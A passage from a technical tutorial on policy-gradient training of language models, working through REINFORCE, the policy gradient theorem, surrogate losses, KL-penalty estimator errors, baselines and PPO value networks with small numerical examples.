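| AA | 0.25 | 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25, the true slope of J. The pathwise derivative was 0 for every response. The formula is also right at other values of θ. AA has probability p² and score 2(1 − p), so the average is 2p²(1 − p), which equals the derivative of p² with respect to θ.

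The estimate from a single response is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so one has to average over many responses to get close to the true slope of 0.25. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of that slope takes about 300 responses, far fewer than one would need to estimate it by changing θ slightly and measuring J again. For real models, noise in the estimate is still the main practical difficulty.

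### Why a token's score averages to zero

Fix everything the model has written so far, and call it the prefix. Over all the tokens that could come next, the average score is

Σᵢ π(i | prefix) ∇log π(i | prefix) = Σᵢ ∇π(i | prefix) = ∇ Σᵢ π(i | prefix) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π again, and the last uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. We can check the result for the logit of "cat". "Cat" is sampled with probability 0.659, and the score for its logit is then +0.341. Another token is sampled with probability 0.341, and the score for the "cat" logit is then −0.659. The average is 0.659 × 0.341 − 0.341 × 0.659 = 0.

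It follows that the estimates average to zero when every response earns the same reward. If all four responses in the two-token example earned 1, the estimates would be +1, 0, 0 and −1, which cancel over many samples. Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves the average estimate unchanged, which is why training recipes can subtract a baseline from the rewards to reduce noise.

The gradient therefore also equals the covariance between reward and score, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* points out. Training increases a weight if the responses this makes more likely tend to get higher rewards than others. Williams similarly described his method as measuring how variations in each unit's behaviour correlate with variations in the reward.

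### Rewards that arrive before a token

Some tasks give rewards along the way, for instance one for each step of a solution. Let rₖ be the reward that arrives after token k, which depends only on the tokens up to and including k, and let sₜ be the score of token t. The total reward times the total score is

Σₜ Σₖ rₖ sₜ

Take any pair in which the reward came before the token, so that k is smaller than t. Once the prefix of token t is fixed, rₖ is a known number, and the average of sₜ is zero, so the average of rₖsₜ is zero too. This holds for every prefix, and hence overall. One can drop all these pairs without changing the average and multiply each token's score only by the rewards that come after it:

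ĝ = Σₜ sₜ × (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T)

The sum in brackets is the *reward-to-go*. Glynn took this step in 1987. He proved that each move's score averages to zero given the past, and one of his algorithms multiplies each score by later costs only. Williams mentioned in 1992 that there is "a potentially better way" to assign credit when rewards arrive during an episode, but left out the details.

Suppose the two-token model receives a reward of 1 immediately after each A it writes. At θ = 0 the expected reward is 2p = 1 and its slope is 0.5. The full product gives 2 for AA and 0 for the other three responses. With the reward-to-go, AA gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, AB gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and BA and BB both give 0. Both sets of estimates average 0.5, but the reward-to-go estimates vary less.

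When the only reward comes at the end of the response, there are no earlier rewards to drop, and every token gets the same multiplier. If a model writes a thousand-token solution with a pointless detour in the middle and reaches the right answer, the update makes every token more likely, including those in the detour. This does no harm when averaged over many samples, because a detour that makes no difference to the answer appears as often in failed solutions as in successful ones, and its effects cancel like those of a constant reward. But it takes many samples for them to cancel. Williams reports that REINFORCE was generally slow, and that the episodic version was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

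### The policy gradient theorem

Sutton and colleagues replaced the reward of a single response with a separate average for each token. In their terms, a language model's state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its action a is the next token. The *action-value* Q(s, a) is the average reward if the model appends a to s and then writes the rest as usual. In the two-token example at θ = 0, Q for a first token A is 0.5, because the second token completes AA half the time, and Q for a first token B is 0.

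Their theorem says

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

where d(s) is the probability that the model passes through state s while writing. (They prove it for a broader class of problems, in which the environment may respond at random and later rewards may count for less.)

For text with one final reward, the proof is short. Let V(s) be the average reward of responses that begin with s. It is the average of the action-values, V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a), so by the product rule

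∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a) + Σ_a π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

Appending a to s leads to a new state, and Q(s, a) is V of that state. (If a ends the response, Q is the reward, whose gradient is zero.) So the same formula can be applied to the gradient in the second term, repeatedly, until every response has ended. Each state s then contributes the term d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a), where d(s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that lead to s. Since J is V of the prompt alone, these terms sum to ∇J, which proves the theorem.

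In the two-token example, the derivative of π with respect to θ is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B at every position.

- At the first position, the contribution is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.125.
- After a first A, Q is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the contribution is 0.25. The model gets there half the time, which makes it 0.125.
- After a first B, both action-values are 0, and so is the contribution.

The total is 0.25 again.

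The formula has no derivative of d(s), although changing the weights also changes which states the model reaches. Sutton and colleagues call this the key feature because it makes the gradient convenient to estimate by sampling. Text sampled from the model contains the states with the right frequencies. The Q of a token already includes the value of reaching the states it leads to.

REINFORCE is the special case that uses the reward actually received, R, in place of Q(s, a). This is correct on average, because Q(s, a) is the average of R over all responses that begin with s and a. It is also noisy, because it uses only one of the many ways the text might have continued. Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned estimate of future reward, and that it had received relatively little attention. They proved that a learned approximation can replace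 the true Q without biasing the gradient if it meets certain conditions on its form and fit. Some methods for reducing noise in language-model training use such an estimate.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on example responses, with the same loss as in pretraining. The gradient step for an example y follows ∇log π_θ(y | x). REINFORCE multiplies this vector by the reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, a REINFORCE step is therefore a supervised step on only the responses with reward 1.

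The two methods diverge after the first step, because REINFORCE requires responses from the current model. Suppose a model writes one token, with a reward of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and starts at p = 0.5. The best policy is always to write A. One could sample a large batch once, weight each sample by its reward, and fine-tune on it until the loss stops falling. Half the samples are A with weight 1 and half are B with weight 0.5, so this training maximises

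0.5 × 1 × log p + 0.5 × 0.5 × log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, its slope with respect to θ is 0.125, the same as the slope of the expected reward. But it peaks at p = 2/3, where the pushes towards A and B balance, so training stops there. REINFORCE would draw new samples at p = 2/3. A would make up two thirds of them, the average estimate of the slope would be about 0.11, and p would keep rising towards 1.

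The difference between a fixed batch and fresh samples is larger when rewards are negative. Training on a fixed batch keeps lowering the log-probability of a response with a negative weight, and the loss has no minimum because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. With fresh samples, the response appears less often as its probability falls, so its average effect on the update shrinks. Drawing a new batch after every step takes a lot of computation for a large model, so developers often take several steps on one batch and weight each sample by an importance ratio, the same ratio of probabilities from which Glynn derived the estimator.

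## 2015 to 2026: turning the estimator into a loss, and a common mistake with the KL penalty

REINFORCE gives an estimate of the gradient, but software for training neural networks needs a loss, which it differentiates automatically. In their 2015 paper on stochastic computation graphs, Schulman and colleagues derived one formula for the gradient of any calculation that combines ordinary functions with random draws. From it they derived a loss that the software can differentiate to get the estimate. The formula also covers cases where the reward for a fixed response depends on the weights, as it does with a KL penalty.

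### One formula for any graph

Some of the nodes in the graph are costs, and training aims to reduce their expected sum. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and the formula works for either.) Theorem 1 of the paper is

∇E[Σ c] = E[ Σ_w Q_w ∇log p(w) + Σ_c ∇c ]

The sum over w has one term for each random draw that θ affects through a path with no other draw in between. Each term is the score of the draw multiplied by Q_w, the total cost downstream of that draw. The sum over c has one term for each cost that θ affects through a path with no draws, and each term is the ordinary derivative of that cost. Both sums treat sampled values as constants. The proof applies the product rule to probability times cost. The first sum comes from the change in the probabilities, and the second comes from the change in the costs.

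In the graph of a response, θ leads through the logits to every token, so every token contributes a term. The reward is downstream of all the tokens, and θ reaches it only through them, so there are no ordinary derivatives to add. What remains is

∇J = E[ Σₜ R ∇log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

which is REINFORCE. If rewards arrive along the way, the ones downstream of a token are those that come after it, so the formula yields the reward-to-go without a separate argument.

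Only the steps between θ and the next draw have to be differentiable. Anything after the draw can be discontinuous or even unknown, which helps with models that use tools. Suppose a model writes a query, a search engine inserts its results into the text, and the model continues. The weights affect the results only through the tokens of the query, so the results add no term of their own to the gradient, and we don't need to know how the engine chose them. Zhang and Ba (2026) train such a model in *EMA Policy Gradient*, and their reward loss includes only the tokens that the model wrote.

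The same calculation can have more than one graph. In the earlier example, x is drawn from a bell curve with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is x². If x is a random node, the formula gives the estimate x²(x − μ). If the random node is instead the noise ε, and x = μ + ε is an ordinary function, no random node lies between μ and the reward, and the estimate is the derivative 2x. Both estimates average 2. The second kind of graph doesn't work for a sampled token, because the token jumps between values as the logits change, and the theorem requires a derivative.

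### The surrogate loss

For N responses to a prompt, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ sg(Rₙ) log π_θ(yₙ | x)

L has a minus sign because optimisers reduce a loss, while training should raise the reward. The function sg, for *stop-gradient*, returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when it differentiates. The gradient of L is therefore minus the average of reward times score. Schulman and colleagues call such an expression a *surrogate* loss.

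A training step looks like this:

1. The model writes the responses. The software does not record the intermediate values that backpropagation would need, since any derivative would stop at the tokens anyway.
2. The grader gives each response a reward.
3. The network runs once over the prompt and each finished response, processing all positions in parallel. This time the software records the intermediate values. The run yields the log-probability of every token.
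4. The software multiplies the log-probabilities by the rewards, held constant, and adds them up to get L.
5. Backpropagation computes the gradient of L, and the optimiser changes the weights.

One can also modify the backward pass instead of writing a loss, much as Williams did. Schulman and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for any graph. It adds the score times the downstream costs wherever the backward pass reaches a random draw.

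L looks like the loss in supervised training, but its value does not measure how well the model performs. In the two-token example, where only AA earns a reward, the loss is −2 log p for the response AA and 0 for the others. The next table gives the average loss over the model's own responses.

| θ | Expected reward J | Average surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.347 |
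| 1 | 0.534 | 0.335 |

The loss is lowest for the worst model, because that model almost never writes AA, so its reward, and therefore its loss, is almost always 0. Adding 1 to every reward would raise the average loss at θ = 0 from 0.347 to 1.733 but leave the average gradient unchanged. Training uses only the gradient, which at θ = 0 averages −0.25, exactly minus the slope of J.

The change in the loss on a fixed set of responses does carry some information about the change in J. Schulman and colleagues prove that if all rewards are positive and do not depend on θ, and the loss is an exact average over responses from the old model, then J rises by at least as much as the loss falls. In the earlier example of fine-tuning on a fixed batch, with a reward of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, the loss falls by about 0.042 as p goes from 0.5 to 2/3, and J rises by 0.083.

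### A penalty that depends on the weights

The KL penalty is β times the *KL divergence* between the model and the reference model, where β sets its strength:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

with the average over responses y that the model being trained writes. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

The weights now enter in two places. They determine which responses the model writes, and they also determine the log-ratio inside the brackets for any given response. In the graph, θ has a path to the penalty that crosses no draw, so Theorem 1 gives two terms:

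∇KL = E[ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇log π(y) ]

The last term is the average score, which is zero. The whole gradient therefore comes from the log-ratio times the score, exactly as if the log-ratio were a penalty from an outside grader. To implement this, one can subtract β times the log-ratio, held constant with sg, from the reward. OpenAI put the penalty in the reward when it trained InstructGPT in 2022.

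The 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, a variant of REINFORCE that compares several responses to the same prompt, popularised the alternative of adding an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the loss. The software then differentiates this estimate with the sampled tokens held fixed, so the penalty's gradient lacks the score term.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this derivative amounts to. They name two open-source projects that may be affected, TRL and Open Instruct, along with the pseudocode in the GRPO and DeepSeek-R1 papers and later papers that borrowed the design. They address whether the code applies the KL penalty its developers intended, not whether training needs one.

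### Three estimates and their derivatives

Practitioners estimate the KL divergence from samples in three common ways, two of them from a blog post by John Schulman. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

- K1, the plain log-ratio: −log w
- K2, the squared estimate: ½(log w)²
- K3, the "variance-reduced" estimate: −log w + w − 1

K1 is correct on average by definition, but it varies widely between samples and can be negative. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the model's own samples, so K3 is also correct on average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. K2 is slightly wrong on average, but close to correct when the two models are similar.

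Consider one token that is A with probability p = σ(θ) = 0.8, under a reference model that gives A and B 0.5 each. The KL divergence is 0.193, and its slope with respect to θ is

p(1 − p) × log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.16 × 1.386 = 0.222

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Derivative for A | Derivative for B | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
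| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

K1 and K3 have the right value and the wrong slope, while K2 has the wrong value and the right slope.

The derivative of K1 is the score, because the reference model does not depend on θ. The score averages to zero, so a K1 loss adds noise to training without adding a penalty. Since the derivative of ½u² is u, the derivative of K2 is the log-ratio times the score, which is the expression Theorem 1 gives for the full gradient.

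For K3, the part that doesn't average to zero is −w times the score, where w = π_ref/π. Weighting the model's samples by w turns an average over the model into an average over the reference model, so the result is −E_ref[∇log π]. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), the divergence with its arguments swapped, which generally differs from the intended one. Tang and Munos call the effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term that K3 adds to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant λ would still give a correct estimate of the KL divergence, but the penalty's average derivative would be λ times as large. In the example it would be 0 for λ = 0, 0.300 for λ = 1 and 0.600 for λ = 2.

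The swap changes the best policy once there is a reward to trade off against the penalty, even though both divergences are smallest when the model equals the reference. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, with β = 0.1 and the same reference. Under the intended penalty, the best policy writes B about 0.005% of the time. Under the swapped penalty, it writes B almost 5% of the time, because KL(π_ref, π) grows without limit as the model's probability for any output the reference would write approaches zero.

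The swap also matters more the further the model has moved. The two slopes are nearly equal at p = 0.55, at 0.0497 and 0.0500, but at p = 0.99 they are 0.045 and 0.49.

Tang and Munos tested the estimates on a toy problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact gradient. They used four samples per step and repeated each experiment 100 times. With more samples, the error of the correct estimate kept shrinking, while the errors from differentiating K1 and K3 levelled off. When they trained the model only to reduce the KL divergence, the K1 loss increased the divergence, probably because the noise moved the weights at random. The K3 loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, neither loss brought the model closer to the intended optimum, and the K3 runs approached the optimum for the swapped divergence instead.

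Later papers repaired the estimates so that one expression has both the right value and the right gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses stop-gradients to combine the value of K3 with the gradient of K2. Zhang and Ba multiply K3 by π/sg(π), a factor that always equals 1 but whose gradient is the score. By the product rule, the multiplication restores the missing term:

(1 − w) × score + (w − 1 − log w) × score = −log w × score

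The right-hand side is the derivative of K2. All these repairs therefore give the same gradient as K2 for every sample and differ from it only in value. As *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes, even K2's gradient is correct only if the samples come from the current model.

### A token's effect on later tokens

So far y has been a single draw. For a response of many tokens, the log-ratio is a sum over positions, and so is the KL divergence. Many programs estimate the divergence at each position and add up the derivatives. Tang and Munos show that this loses part of the gradient even if the estimate at every position is correct.

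Let ℓₜ be the log-ratio at token t and sₜ its score. Each ℓ is a cost, and the costs downstream of token t include the log-ratios at all later positions, since the token is part of the text from which both models compute them. Theorem 1 therefore gives

∇KL = E[ Σₜ sₜ × (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ]

A sum of token losses keeps only the terms sₜ × ℓₜ, so it penalises a token for being unusual under the reference model but not for leading to an unusual continuation.

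Suppose θ controls only the first of two tokens, and that token is A with probability 0.5 under both the model and the reference. After an A, the model's second token has the distribution from the example above, with a KL divergence of 0.193. After a B, the second token has the same distribution in both models. The total divergence is 0.193 times the probability of A, plus the divergence of the first token, which is at its minimum. The slope of the total with respect to θ is therefore 0.25 × 0.193 = 0.048, but the slope of the token loss is zero because the first token's distribution matches the reference. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of sampling would not help, because the missing part is the first token's effect on what the model writes next.

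With K3, summing the token losses gives a gradient that is further from the intended one. The sum uses the swapped divergence at each position, but the preceding text comes from the model being trained. For the swapped divergence between whole responses, that text would have to come from the reference model. According to Tang and Munos, the resulting gradient is not part of the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

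### What happened in training

The errors did not always matter. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answer. At β = 0.001, the K3 loss and the correct gradient produced about the same reward for a given KL divergence. They suspect that the model stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal, as in the example with p = 0.55. The K1 loss did worst at every β, moving the model furthest from the reference for the same reward.

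The results differed in another experiment, where the model started far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence on the smaller model's own responses. Among the token-by-token losses, the one with the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens worked better still, especially with methods to reduce the noise.

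Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared the variants in longer training runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They put K1 or K3 either in the loss, where the software computes only the ordinary derivative, or in the reward, where only the score term remains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. The next table compares their findings with each variant's average slope in the one-token example.

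| Variant | Slope in the one-token example (correct: 0.222) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |

The slope for K3 in the reward has the wrong sign, so in this example the penalty would push the model away from the reference. K3 is larger for B, the rarer token, so the penalty makes B even rarer. In general, the average gradient for this variant is the correct gradient minus the gradient of the swapped divergence, which here is 0.222 − 0.300. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the variant's high bias and variance. They suggest the added noise caused the instability with K1 in the loss.

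K1 in the reward also gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain in accuracy was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, subjects outside its training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. A shorter experiment with Qwen at β = 0.1 used the estimates in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of Theorem 1. K3 in both places beat K3 in the loss alone, and it did best of all the variants on the science questions.

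This supports Tang and Munos's view that the gradient should match the intended penalty, but it differs from their finding that K3 in the loss did as well as the correct gradient on mathematics. Shah and colleagues used a β at least 50 times as large and measured accuracy on test questions, while Tang and Munos measured reward during training. The comparison by Shah and colleagues also changes two things at once, because K1 in the reward uses the intended divergence and includes each token's effect on later ones, and K3 in the loss does neither. Testing K2 in the loss would have separated the two, but they left it out. They also could not explain the gap in accuracy from their measurements of the trained models.

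Even a correct KL penalty does not always help. In the same study, accuracy fell as β rose, and the model trained without a KL penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The penalty was more useful when the samples came from older copies of the model. Training on those samples was unstable without the penalty, and either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it.

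Zhang and Ba disagree about later tokens. They accept that the token-by-token penalty is not the gradient of the stated objective, but they recommend it for models that reason at length because the full gradient penalises every token for all the divergence that follows it. On seven sets of questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered with a search engine, GRPO with the token-by-token penalty averaged 31.2%, while WARP, which penalises the whole response, averaged 10.6%. This is weak evidence about the penalty because the methods differ in other ways. For example, WARP uses a moving average of the trained model's weights as its reference. When Zhang and Ba gave GRPO a moving reference too, it reached 34.8%.

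They also found that deliberately using the swapped divergence can be a good choice. They computed the penalty exactly for the 32 most likely tokens at each position and estimated the rest by sampling. This way, the swapped divergence averaged 42.3% on the same questions and the usual one 36.4%, though adding a term that shifts probability towards less likely tokens raised the usual one to 42.5%. Developers may therefore have good reasons to want the penalty that K3 in the loss applies, but the code doesn't show whether they chose it deliberately.

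### Models that also choose positions

Theorem 1 requires a term for every random draw that the weights influence, and some language models draw more than tokens. A *masked diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest, until the text is complete. The model therefore chooses the order in which to fill the blanks as well as the tokens. Different orders can lead to the same text, so the probability of a finished text is a sum over too many orders to compute. Theorem 1 avoids this sum because it uses only the probability of each draw that led to the text.

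These models usually keep the predictions they are most confident in. This rule has the same problem as greedy decoding, because the chosen positions are a step function of the logits. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, replace the rule with a random draw in which confident predictions are more likely to stay. Each step then contributes the score of the predicted tokens and the score of the chosen positions, both multiplied by the reward. The earlier method DCoLT trained a separate module to choose the positions, but many other earlier methods included only the score of the tokens.

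Leaving out the position term can hide a way to improve. Suppose a weight φ affects only which of two blanks the model fills first. The model starts with the left blank with probability q = σ(φ), and its answer is then correct 80% of the time, against 50% if it starts with the right blank. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.3q, and its slope with respect to φ at q = 0.5 is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The token scores do not involve φ, so without the position term the estimated slope is zero. Raajesh and colleagues construct a similar case to prove that the token term alone can miss a direction that raises the expected reward.

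They tested the position term on LLaDA-8B-Instruct by comparing their method with their own version of an earlier one, which lacked only that term. With responses of 128 tokens, the term raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0% on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and from 33.1% to 37.4% on harder mathematics (MATH500). The gains on two programming tests were between 2 and 3 points. Final accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points across three training runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. To save computation, both methods treat tokens from several neighbouring steps as if the model had chosen them all at once, so neither gradient is exact.

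The position term adds almost no computation because it uses logits that the network has already computed. Its benefit grew when the model had more positions to choose from. On arithmetic with 256-token responses, the gain was 2.6 points when the model filled one block of 32 positions at a time, and 4.4 points when it could fill the whole response in any order.

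## From 2015: noise in the estimate, and the baselines that reduce it

The surrogate loss has the correct gradient on average, but each training step uses only one batch of responses, and the estimate from one batch can be far off. The usual measure of this noise is the variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean. In the two-token example at θ = 0, the estimate is 1 for AA and 0 for the other three responses, so its variance is 0.25 × 1² − 0.25² = 0.1875. Halving the variance halves the number of responses needed for the same accuracy, and generating responses takes much of the computation in this kind of training.

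### Why long responses are noisy

The estimate from one response is R × S, where S = s₁ + … + s_T is the sum of the token scores. Each token's score averages to zero whatever the text before it. For two positions k < t, the product s_k · s_t therefore averages to zero too, for the same reason that rewards received before token t drop out of its update. When we square the sum, all the cross terms average out:

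E[‖S‖²] = E[‖s₁‖²] + … + E[‖s_T‖²]

Here ‖S‖ is the length of the vector S. No term on the right is negative, so the total grows with the number of tokens, as in a random walk. The final reward then multiplies the whole sum. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names long responses and a single reward at the end as the main sources of noise in training language models.

To isolate the effect of length, suppose the model writes T tokens instead of two, each an A with probability p = σ(θ), and the reward is 1 if the first token is an A. At θ = 0 the true slope is 0.25 for any T, because only the first token affects the reward. But every later token adds noise to the estimate, whose variance is T/8 − 1/16. The variance is 0.1875 for two tokens, as before, and about 125 for a thousand. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the slope takes about 300 responses of two tokens,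 but about 200,000 responses of a thousand tokens.

Real text is less noisy than this because most tokens are easy to predict. In a model like this one, a token written with probability 0.99 contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the mean square, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. Length is therefore only a rough guide to the noise in a response. Li and colleagues estimated the sum of squared token scores for responses to the same prompt and found that the longer responses had lower totals.

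### Subtracting a baseline

Williams's formula already contained a remedy, the number b that he subtracted from the reward. With a baseline, the estimate is

ĝ = (R − b) × S

If b does not depend on the sampled response, the subtracted term averages to E[b S] = b E[S] = 0, so the estimate stays unbiased. The difference R − b is called the *advantage*. The baseline can depend on the prompt, the current weights and other responses to the same prompt. The baseline for a single token can also depend on the text before that token, because the token's score averages to zero whatever that text is.

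A baseline that depends on the sampled response can ruin the estimate. In the extreme case, b equals the reward of that response, so the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing.

The next table gives the estimate for each response in the two-token example at θ = 0, with three baselines. The mean reward is 0.25.

| Response | S | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | +1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
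| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | | 0.1875 | 0.09375 | 0.0625 |

Without a baseline, BB has no effect on the update because its reward is 0. With a positive baseline, its advantage and score are both negative, so it also pushes θ up. A badly chosen baseline adds noise. With b = 2, the average is still 0.25, but the variance is 1.1875.

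### Why the mean reward is not the best baseline

The baseline doesn't affect the average of the estimate, so the variance is smallest when the mean square is smallest. The mean square is a quadratic function of b:

E[(R − b)² ‖S‖²] = E[R² ‖S‖²] − 2b E[R ‖S‖²] + b² E[‖S‖²]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[R ‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²]

The baseline b* is an average of the rewards, weighted by each response's squared score. Li and colleagues trace it to Dayan (1991), Weaver and Tao, and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004). In the two-token example, AB and BA have a score of zero, so they add no noise whatever the baseline is, and they get no weight in the average. AA and BB have equal squared scores and rewards of 1 and 0, so b* is 0.5.

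Any other baseline b adds (b − b*)² E[‖S‖²] to the variance. The mean reward equals b* only if rewards and squared scores are uncorrelated. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) calls the mean the optimal baseline, which is therefore not true in general. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calls it "near-optimal", but it can be far from optimal. When p reaches 0.9 in the two-token example, AA makes up 81% of responses and has a small score of 0.2, while the rare failures have large scores, −0.8 for AB and BA and −1.8 for BB. The best baseline is then 0.18, and the mean reward is 0.81. The variance is 0.0003 with the best baseline, 0.006 with no baseline, and 0.072 with the mean. Using the mean gives about twelve times the variance of using no baseline, because subtracting it multiplies the failures' large scores by −0.81.

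A real model has billions of weights, and its successful and failed responses may have scores of similar length, so the mean need not do this badly. Computing b* exactly would require a separate backward run for each response to find the length of its gradient, so most methods use an estimate of the mean reward instead.

### Early sequence-level training

In late 2015 Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE to networks that translated sentences, summarised news and captioned images. The rewards were scores for the whole text, such as BLEU, which measures how much of the wording a translation shares with a human one. Their method, MIXER, started with supervised training, then used REINFORCE for the last few tokens of each text and gradually extended it towards the beginning. The baseline was a small linear model's prediction of the reward from the network's internal state.

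Rennie and colleagues simplified the baseline in 2017 with *self-critical* training for image captions. The network generates one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, and the greedy caption's reward is the baseline. This needs no second model, and it adds no bias because the greedy caption doesn't depend on the random draws. But this baseline doesn't always reduce noise. In the two-token example with θ just above 0, greedy decoding gives AA, so the baseline is 1 and the variance is 0.1875, the same as with no baseline.

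In a 2020 paper, Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the reward caused the reported improvements in translation. When they replaced the translation score with a constant reward of 1, the trained model improved by a similar amount. The true gradient for a constant reward is zero, so the improvement could not have come from learning which translations were good. They attributed it to a side effect of training, which concentrated probability on tokens that were already likely. With a baseline of 1, every update in this test would have been zero. They also found that a good token that started with low probability would take impractically long to become the most likely one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer responded in 2021 by testing a wider range of set-ups, including translation of kinds of text the model had not been trained on. They found that the reward did matter, and that results depended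 on how it was scaled and how widely the model explored.

### Value networks

When developers began to train large models on human preferences, most used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a method from 2017 that also limits how far each batch can move the model's probabilities. PPO has a separate baseline for every token. A second network, the *value network* or critic, provides this baseline by predicting the final reward from the text so far. According to Lambert, this network is usually another copy of the language model, trained to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

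With perfect predictions, this reduces variance more than any constant baseline. In the two-token example at θ = 0, the expected reward is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after an A and 0 after a B. If each token's baseline is the expected reward just before it, the variance falls to 0.047, compared with 0.0625 for the best constant baseline.

The predictions can also replace the reward itself. The first token's multiplier is then the change in the predicted reward when the model writes that token, which is +0.25 for an A and −0.25 for a B. The second draw no longer affects the first token's update, and the variance falls to 0.016. But inaccurate predictions can now bias the estimate, which they would not do if used only as a baseline. If the network has not learned to tell the two prefixes apart and predicts 0.25 after both, the first token's multiplier is always zero and the estimate averages 0.125,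 half the true slope.

PPO normally mixes the two approaches through *generalised advantage estimation*, which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, each token's multiplier is the reward actually received minus the prediction. At λ = 0, it is the change from one prediction to the next. Lower values of λ reduce noise but make the estimate depend more on the value network.

### The return to simpler estimators

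In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this machinery solves a problem that language models hardly have. The evidence that REINFORCE was too noisy for text came from networks with random or weak starting weights, including Ranzato's. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each position, which keeps the scores small. A value network also takes a lot of memory, and with it PPO may have to hold four models at once: the one being trained, the reference, the reward model and the value network.

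They first varied λ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to be helpful and harmless. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and then 0, so the added bias outweighed the benefit of less noise. They then compared PPO with simpler methods on that task and on summarising Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of each model's responses that GPT-4 preferred to reference responses.

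| Method | Summaries (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a value network as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

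A running average of all past rewards did at least as well as a value network that made a prediction for every token. The gap to PPO is harder to interpret, because poor settings may explain some of it. On dialogue, the PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 61 for leave-one-out with four responses. The models handled at most 512 tokens of text, so the finding that noise is no practical concern may not carry over to models that reason for thousands of tokens.

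### Leave-one-out and the group average

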